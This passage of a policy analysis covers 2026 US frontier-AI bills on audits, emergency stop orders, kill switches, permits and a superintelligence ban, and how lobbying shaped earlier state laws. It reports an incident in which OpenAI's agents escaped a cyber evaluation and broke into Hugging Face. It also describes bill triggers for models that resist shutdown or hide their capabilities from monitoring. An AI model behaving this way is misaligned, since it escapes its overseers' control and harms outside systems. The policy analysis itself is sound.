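When Governor Hochul signed New York's amendments in March 2026, neither California's frontier law nor New York's required a developer to let an outsider check its safety work, and neither let an official take a dangerous model out of use. Within six months, Illinois had enacted a yearly audit requirement, California had begun to regulate auditors, and members of Congress had introduced bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down a model or would ban a whole class of models.

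These proposals use three kinds of control. An outside audit is an inspection of the developer by a separate firm. A stop order is a government instruction to suspend a particular model that the developer was otherwise free to train, use or sell. A permit, or licence, is official consent that anyone needs before developing or releasing any model in a defined class.

| | Audit | Stop order | Permit |
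|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A private firm | A government official | A government agency |
| When? | At regular intervals | When the official finds a danger or an incident | Before training or release |
| What happens if the answer is no? | A bad report, and perhaps a lawsuit | The developer must suspend the model | The developer may not start |
| What follows harm? | The report may serve as evidence | The official can order a halt | The agency can withdraw the permit |
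| What if nobody acts? | The model stays in use | The model stays in use | The model stays blocked |
| Does the prior restraint objection apply? | No, though the rules on compelled speech do | Yes, if the model is speech | Yes, if the model is speech, and with most force |

### Audits in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Legislators had passed it in May by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added an audit requirement, more duties on internal whistleblower reports and a bar on local AI rules.

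The Illinois act requires audits of frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must publish a redacted audit report, send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and keep the full text while the model is in service and for five years afterward, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026).

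*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois auditor checks compliance. This fills the largest gap in SB 53, which has no auditor to discover a broken promise. But the auditor cannot fault a company for promising too little. If a framework commits the company only to "appropriate measures", a clean report is nearly worthless. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from transparency to independent verification, which is accurate but incomplete.

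Pritzker said he signed the act because he wanted Illinois to be a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Supporters argued that the act filled a gap left by slow federal action.

On 9 September Governor Newsom of California signed two bills regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 governs how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued that the public was learning of AI's potential risks to humanity and that oversight had to increase. The Assembly passed his bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

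The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have created a state commission on AI standards. The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which would also have written the rules for auditors under SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The two laws appear to let developers choose whether to hire such an organisation. If qualified auditors are as scarce as California's legislators feared when they drafted SB 53, the laws may still matter to Illinois, whose first audits begin on the day California's criteria are due.

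### A federal judge of adequacy

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, a federal bill with two layers of outside review. The first layer resembles the Illinois audit and would cover developers above 10^26 operations that, over three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI and had revenue above $50 million.

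The second layer would cover only developers with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years. Each would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were good enough. The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then state whether the response was adequate. A company that ignored the report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no such fine for a company that responds but makes no changes, although the department would have to specify in its rules when corrective action is mandatory.

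A verifier needs a standard to judge adequacy, and SB 53 has none. The FRONTIER Act would require enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If a verifier expected a model to bring $40 billion of benefits and carry a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion, and the model would pass on this arithmetic. The standard could therefore allow very large risks if the benefits were also large, and it depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well.

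The verifier also has mixed incentives. The company chooses the verifier, which gives the verifier some reason to be lenient. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

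Neither layer could block a release, so the prior restraint objection does not apply. The compelled speech objection is stronger, because a company would have to publish on its own website a redacted report containing another firm's opinion of its safety. Like New York's law, the bill would also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but the fine would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

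### Orders to stop one model

The strongest part of the FRONTIER Act is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's SB 53 does, but adds help with a cyber weapon. Its definition could therefore cover criminals directing a model step by step to attack a water system, which California's does not.

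"Imminent" may be weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster five years away. A court would probably require more urgency because the section is headed "Emergency Orders", but the drafters could have made that requirement explicit.

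The Secretary can serve a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close for that. The developer has 10 days after service to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary must make available the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses no later than 45 days after service. If the Secretary issues a final order before then, with written findings, it lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.

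Under the bill, no court may review the provisional order before there is a final one, except to hear claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer may sue in the federal district court in Washington, where it must show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. The model stays suspended unless the court decides otherwise.

The same week, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a second bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down.

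| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
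| Appeal within the department | Decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
| First review by a court | After the final order, constitutional claims excepted | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| Highest fine for disobedience | $10 million a day, and prison if wilful | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would apply only after an incident, but in some cases the incident need not have hurt anyone. One trigger is conduct that the developer did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The others apply when a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, conceals its abilities or actions from monitoring, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This last trigger could cover many ordinary malfunctions, though the bill requires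 the government's response to be proportionate.

An order under the Kill Switch Act stays in force if officials do nothing, because an unanswered appeal fails. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Secretary keeps justifying it. That rule is much safer for a developer stopped by mistake, but riskier if the danger is real and the department is slow to justify the order.

Fei-Fei Li's complaint about SB 1047 could apply here too. The bill does not expressly limit the shutdown duty to copies the company controls, and nobody can shut down copies that others have downloaded. However, the bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means, so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights. Homeland Security would also have to consider how weights are distributed when it wrote the rules.

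If a model is speech, a stop order resembles what the Supreme Court struck down in *Near v. Minnesota*. The FRONTIER Act's procedure also differs from the one *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. Under the Act, the hearing takes place inside the department that issued the order, six weeks may pass before a judge sees the case, and the developer must sue. The government's best answer is that it is stopping a machine from carrying out attacks, as the court in *Corley* stopped a program because of what it did. That answer is stronger for an order against internal use, which keeps nothing from the public, than for one that blocks the release of weights.

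The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress enacted both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no such power, and the department would have to reply that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk.

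Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting their own bill. In September 2026 Reuters reported its terms, citing two Senate aides and others close to the talks, and Stan (2026) summarised them in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

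As described, this looks like a stop order issued before release, since a company could presumably proceed if the government did not object. But the negotiators had published no text, and they still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. If the law made a company wait for the results, it would in effect need a licence to release its model. An executive order of 2 June already asks companies to voluntarily let officials test models' advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

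### The break-ins of summer 2026

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act pointed to a cyber incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and said it involved two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying that powerful systems "can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention". Moran called the bill a matter of stewardship in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026), and said elsewhere that AI should keep advancing.

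The break-in strengthened the case for the bill but probably did not inspire it. The published text has a drafting date of 13 July, a week before OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible. The Illinois legislature had passed its audit requirement in May, and Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of their wider AI package on 4 June. That draft required licensed outside auditors to check large developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

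The incident shows how SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act differ, because it was a loss of control with no reported injuries. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents broke out during a cyber evaluation. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably owed California no report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt, and the same deadline applies to the theft of weights. A company in OpenAI's position that identified its agents on 20 July would have had until 23 July to report the incident.

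A stop order would have been more doubtful. The Secretary of Commerce would have needed evidence that the same agents might cause more than $1 billion of damage, which one break-in at a software site does not prove. The Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that an evaluation is structured testing, and the government could have replied that a test is no longer structured once the agents reach somebody else's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports the government's argument, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Its sponsors should clarify the exception, since it may cover their best example.

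### A permit and a ban

In September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest bill of the year, H.R. 10538. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or release superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of other "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models.

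Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill as a permit system because of that second rule. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which laboratories could work on advanced AI. Its secretary would have complete access to their buildings and computers, and could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed. The scheme in *Certified Safe* also required permission before training, but it fixed the main threshold at 10^26 operations and specified what applicants had to submit. If a judge treats models as speech, a permit is harder to defend in court when the licensing official has wide discretion, because an official with no fixed criteria could favour some speakers over others.

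The definition of superintelligence is the other difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. Most writers would call that artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond human ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president suggested that the model might qualify as general intelligence. If he was right, the ban would apply to a product already on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise the model's destruction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured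 systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test, but the Hugging Face agents had arguably already entered secured systems without authorisation.

A company that evaded the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A person who did so would face up to 20 years in prison. Employees could also lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

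Sanders and Casar presented the bill as an answer to the break-ins. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said that companies were losing control of their technology "with potentially cataclysmic results", and Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". A food truck does usually need a permit before it opens, but food inspectors have clearer standards to apply than AI inspectors would.

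The usual objection to such bills is competition with China. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says this is the argument he hears against safety rules. He wants American laboratories to work with Chinese ones on testing methods. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Neither approach helps much if China won't cooperate, and the objection applies more strongly to a pause that binds only American companies than to an audit that lets them keep working.

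Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a permit earlier in this Congress. The Senate referred his bill to committee on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they complied with a federal testing programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the minimum fine as $1 million a day.

### After the elections

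By 1 December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. On 17 September Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package. In the November elections Democrats won control of both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

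That improves the bills' chances of being considered, but they still have no clear path to becoming law. President Trump can veto them, and an override would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. The Senate draft is also in a weaker position, because two of its three negotiators will lose their posts, John Thune as majority leader and Ted Cruz as committee chairman. Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act again, and Moran will help lead a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety. It is uncertain whether moderate Democrats will support the Sanders–Casar bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January, and his agenda includes independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

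Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, is the most contested part of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal act, and general laws, such as negligence law, would still apply.

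Supporters of preemption want one set of rules in place of what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork. Critics answer that federal law would cap protections when it should set a minimum, and worker and consumer advocates object to losing state laws already in use. The Senate sided with opponents in 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have limited the freeze to three years, but the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

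The clause would also apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. During that year, no statute might require them to have a framework. A court could read the word "new" as leaving existing state laws in force, though the sponsors plainly did not intend that.

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement. Her version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

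## How much of the change the critics caused

SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all lost duties as they were revised, and each had critics who wanted lighter ones. The critics did not necessarily cause these changes. A governor may want a lighter law without any prompting, and drafters sometimes delete a clause because they find it doesn't work.

Critics influenced a bill if its text changed in a way that it would not have changed without them. Nobody can rerun a legislative session to find out, so the case for influence rests on three tests of each edit:

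- Did the new wording match something a critic had asked for?
- Did the request come first?
- Would another cause have produced the same edit anyway?

If an edit fails either of the first two tests, the critics almost certainly did not cause it. Even if it passes both, it may have had another cause, so most of the argument is about the last test.

One of the June 2024 edits to SB 1047 matched a critic's complaint but had a different purpose. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained in a letter that the bill gave "special treatment" to models built on existing ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included that complaint in the same document in which it tightened the rules on such models. But the trade group feared that start-ups training new models would lose out to companies building on the incumbents' models, while committee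 staff wanted to close a loophole for a developer's copies of its own model. The staff would presumably have made the edit without the letter.

A drafter may also leave out a clause because they expect a fight over it, and the tests miss this influence because comparing later texts will not reveal the omission.

### Letters, lists and lobbyists

Most of the bargaining over these bills left no public trace. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press asked the California legislature for records that might show who had shaped SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee sent an archive of letters from dozens of organisations and companies. It disclosed no direct communications with Senator Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but does not require it to withhold them. The legislature does not publish online who changes a bill. When the reporters asked who had taken part in the September cuts,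 Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

California lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not the changes it wanted. The Public Press established that Anthropic had hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies.

Public committee papers list the bills' opponents, but the lists are hard to interpret. In June 2024, 21 organisations opposed SB 1047 or demanded amendments. They included the main technology trade groups, but also the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, neither of which had an obvious stake in frontier models. By the time of the veto, the Public Press counted 165 opponents. A year later, nine organisations opposed SB 53 and more than 50 supported it, including Anthropic, the California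 Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California. The shorter list suggests that a lighter bill provoked less opposition, but it doesn't measure the opponents' influence. The drafters still cut the bill to address their concerns, although supporters far outnumbered them.

### Requests and edits

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the final hearing, attributes that bill's cuts to a wish "to address opposition concerns". Few of the other edits have such a clear reason on record. The table compares the main ones with the requests that preceded them.

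| Edit | Who had asked | Reason on record | Did critics cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence in SB 1047's first draft, February 2024 | Andreessen, Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan opposed licences in 2023, before there was a bill | None | Not shown, since there was no licence to remove |
| Frontier Model Division removed, August 2024 | Anthropic, in July | Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account | Probably |
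| "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", August 2024 | Trade groups attacked the bill's standards as vague; Anthropic's proposal relied on reasonable care | The sponsor's lawyer said nobody can foresee every harm | Probably |
| No fines on developers before harm or imminent danger, August 2024 | Anthropic, in July | As for the Division | Very probably |
| SB 53 cut back, September 2025 | Trade groups and AI companies | "To address opposition concerns" | Yes for the cuts as a whole, unclear for most single ones |
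| RAISE Act's release ban removed, agreed December 2025 | OpenAI and an industry-funded political group wanted California's text | The governor said the duties lacked "adequate specificity" | Probably, through the governor |

Critics of licensing caused little of the change in the first row. They published their objections before Wiener announced his plans in September 2023, so he may have had them in mind. But in his outline he already asked developers mainly for information, and a state had practical reasons to avoid licensing, such as the difficulty of supervising training elsewhere, that would have been enough without the critics.

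The August 2024 edits are a much better case of critics changing the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), two founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants disclosure of training data, blamed the edits on "the tech lobby" in *California SB 1047*. They compared the new penalties to holding an offshore driller accountable for negligence only after a spill. The comparison ignores the state's power to seek an injunction beforehand, and "the tech lobby" is too broad, because the edits closely follow Anthropic's letter of 23 July and the trade groups went on opposing the bill. The Division may also have been vulnerable because the bill was then before the Appropriations Committee, which looks at what bills cost the state.

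Staff recorded a reason for SB 53's September cuts as a whole, but it is harder to say who caused each one. The drafters made them in stages. The Appropriations Committee considered SB 53 with some 260 other bills in the suspense file, a procedure in which members decide privately which bills advance. The bill emerged on 29 August with a weakening amendment, and a much longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

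The critics' objections most clearly match the changes to the bill on whistleblower protections. The letters in the archive show strong objections to the protections in the early drafts. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage they might suffer if too many insiders could speak out. The final text protects only employees in safety roles.

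The final bill also matches a small part of what OpenAI requested. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). The bill's incident-reporting provisions let the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance at least as strict as the state's, but they do not include the European code.

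The higher revenue threshold, by contrast, contradicted the opponents' public position. After the cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third trade group wrote jointly that the bill should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since small companies can build dangerous models. The developers that gained from the change had revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and if anyone spoke for them, they did so in private.

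The joint letter also lists requests that were not met. The trade groups wanted developers to have 60 days to correct a breach before the state could fine them, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and a clear statement that developers aren't responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They still called the reduced maximum fine excessive for a paperwork error.

A change from "shall" to "may" doesn't reliably show that a bill's critics won. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that lobbyists ask for each "shall" to become a "may", and that late changes can leave a bill meaningless. SB 1047 was edited this way in April 2024, when the test for exempting a model from most duties became optional. This didn't weaken the bill, because the exemption benefited developers.

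In New York, Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had lobbied her to follow California. But she might have chosen California's text without any lobbying, because she also wanted the states' rules to match. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, quotes her praising "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

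The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, the new oversight office and some wording, such as a duty to explain in "detail" how a company handles risks. They lost the release ban and the coverage test based on computing spending, which would have reached well-funded developers with little revenue. The Public Press credited them with preserving the bill's stronger liability provisions, but that is too generous given how far the fines fell.

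The companies' gains in California thus also affected New York's bill. When Hochul looked for a replacement text, SB 53 had no audit requirement and defined incidents narrowly. If it had kept the audit requirement, her proposal would probably have included one too.

### Whose objections left a mark

The evidence of influence is weakest for critics who opposed licensing on free-speech grounds. None of the recorded reasons for edits mentions the First Amendment, and neither do the passages the committee quoted from the Chamber of Commerce's letters in 2024 and 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group known for its work on free speech online, appears on the June 2024 list under "support if amended". Constitutional doubts may have discouraged drafters from requiring a licence, but nobody involved has said so.

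The argument about innovation had more effect, mostly through the veto. It also changed with the legislation. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress warned that liability would stifle small technology companies, and some critics claimed that developers could go to jail. In 2025, Transformer reported, industry complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then at Encode, said that some of these opponents were "just never going to be happy". He may be right about some, but a lighter bill should draw milder complaints, and most of those who opposed the 2024 bill were no longer listed as opponents by 2025.

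Companies worried about cost and liability got the most changes. They had specific requests, which are easier to grant than a general plea to protect innovation, and they could offer something in return. Anthropic offered its support, and the drafters could hope that the other companies would at least oppose the bill less.

Critics who found the bills too weak also caused changes. The Future of Life Institute had asked for outside checks before the June 2024 amendments made audits compulsory, and in July 2025 the committee added audits to SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener why a catastrophe should require 100 deaths, and the threshold fell to 50. These gains were mostly temporary. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, both supported early drafts of SB 53 and regretted the final text. Tracy Rosenberg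 of Oakland Privacy said that as California's only AI safety law it would be "nowhere near good enough".

California's bills grew stricter in open committee hearings, in June 2024 and July 2025, and lighter in the closed stages that followed. New York's bill lost its ban in private talks with the governor. This fits the view that companies do best out of public sight, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because one committee under one chair made both sets of stricter edits. Its members may have favoured audits more than other legislators did.

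### Anthropic, two governors and an expert report

How much the critics influenced the August 2024 amendments depends on whether Anthropic counts as a critic. Anthropic wanted amendments and got many of them, so it meets the definition of influence better than anyone else. But unlike the trade groups, it accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe that the developer's own poor plan had helped to cause. If "the critics" means the people who wanted no bill, they influenced the amendments only indirectly, because the threat of their opposition made Anthropic's support valuable.

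In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53. It gave Wiener's office what Mebust called technical assistance, and it argued in a letter to the Assembly that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and its rivals already followed. Without a law, it wrote, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Because Anthropic already published its safety policy, it had an interest in making that argument and in a law that required little more than it already did. This helps to explain why a developer and the bill's sponsors could agree on disclosure.

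Governors influenced the bills more than any company did. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with its release ban and yearly audits, and New York's passed the RAISE Act with its release ban. Critics had failed to stop either bill in the legislature, but in each state they then needed to persuade only the governor.

The evidence that critics persuaded Newsom is fairly good. In June 2024, the Chamber's coalition complained that SB 1047 regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and three months later Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The coalition says it had also argued by then that small developers can build dangerous models, which became Newsom's first reason for the veto. So two of his four reasons match arguments that the state's main business lobby was already making, though he rejected its preference for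 leaving AI regulation to the federal government.

Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 anyway. Its opponents also included members of Congress from his own party and Fei-Fei Li. Jim Steyer, the founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, offered a cruder explanation in 2025, before Newsom decided on SB 53: "He needs money from the tech industry." Newsom then signed SB 53, which most of the industry had opposed or wanted to amend further, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

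The argument about small models was a case for a broader law, but Newsom signed a narrower one. The Chamber's coalition also repeated the argument against SB 53, so in practice it served as a reason to oppose whichever bill was under consideration.

The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto explains part of the move to disclosure. Transformer noted that its recommendations mostly resembled the policies he had just vetoed, except that it contained no serious discussion of legal liability. SB 53 accordingly created no new liability for harm. The drafters can cite the report to justify that choice but not the September cuts, since the report favoured outside assessment and the final bill has no audits. The July text followed the report fairly closely, so the changes between July and September are the best measure of what the opponents obtained in 2025.

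The critics' influence cannot be fully separated from the report's. Newsom commissioned the report because of a veto that critics had urged, and one of its three leaders had been among those critics. If the critics caused the veto, they also helped cause the report.

### Threats from Washington

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed on 1 July. California drafters who feared federal preemption might have chosen a less strict bill to avoid provoking Congress.

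The dates don't support the idea that the threat of a federal freeze made the drafters cut back SB 53. Wiener published the expanded bill a week after the Senate voted against the freeze, and the committee made it stricter on 16 July. When the drafters cut it back in late August and early September, the freeze had already been defeated, at least for the time being.

The second attempt came from the White House on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order may have made matching California more attractive, because the complaint about a patchwork of 50 regimes is weaker when the largest states have similar rules. But it threatened lighter state laws as well as stricter ones,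 and Hochul used the signing to attack the federal government for not protecting people from AI.

Fear of preemption did shape what companies asked for. Lehane welcomed New York's law but repeated that OpenAI would prefer a single national standard, and Anthropic expressed the same preference when it endorsed SB 53. A company that expects a federal law eventually can tolerate two similar state laws in the meantime, and they might serve as a model for Congress.

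### What the drafters wanted

Wiener told the Assembly committee in September 2025 that SB 53 was "very light touch". He was defending it to a Republican who worried about innovation, so the phrase may reflect his audience more than his preferences. Shortly after the expert report came out, he had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions to improve the bill. The companies still asked for changes, but his invitation makes them look less like opponents who forced an edit and more like participants in writing the bill.

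The sponsors also shared some of the companies' premises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of the bill, defended transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" for a field in which nobody knows what the harms will be. Gandhi defended the narrower whistleblower clause as a balance between protecting the public and trade secrets.

Still, light rules were not Wiener's first choice. In 2024 he got a ban on unsafe release through both chambers, and in July 2025 he agreed to outside audits. He seems to have wanted the strongest bill that Newsom would sign, and to have learned from the veto roughly how strong that could be. If so, the critics influenced SB 53 most through the 2024 veto, a year before the bill was amended.

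### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's position changed more than any other company's. Fifteen months after Altman asked Congress to require licences, the company opposed SB 1047, which did not require them, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. By May 2025 Altman wanted lighter federal rules, and in August Lehane asked for a way around California's disclosure requirements. By December the company had lobbied for New York to adopt those requirements, and Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction".

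Politico reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, including Lehane.

Altman and OpenAI preferred federal action throughout, but the rules they wanted changed. The critics of licensing may have persuaded Altman, though he has not credited them. It may also be that a licence was easy to recommend while no legislator was drafting one, and that the burdens of regulation became clearer once states wrote duties with fines attached. The second explanation fits the dates better, since OpenAI's public opposition began with the first bill that might have bound it.

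Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suspected in September 2025 that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", and said it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. The second point overlooks Altman's fairly detailed testimony of 2023, though the company never turned it into a bill. Brundage's suspicion fits the August letter better than it fits OpenAI's support for New York's law, unless the company saw a copy of SB 53 as the best available way to avoid the stronger act that the legislature had already passed.

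By 2026 the industry had split publicly. Brockman and his wife helped fund Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, used money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei to campaign for stricter rules. Brockman's donations were personal, but they make it hard to describe OpenAI's leadership as neutral on state legislation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

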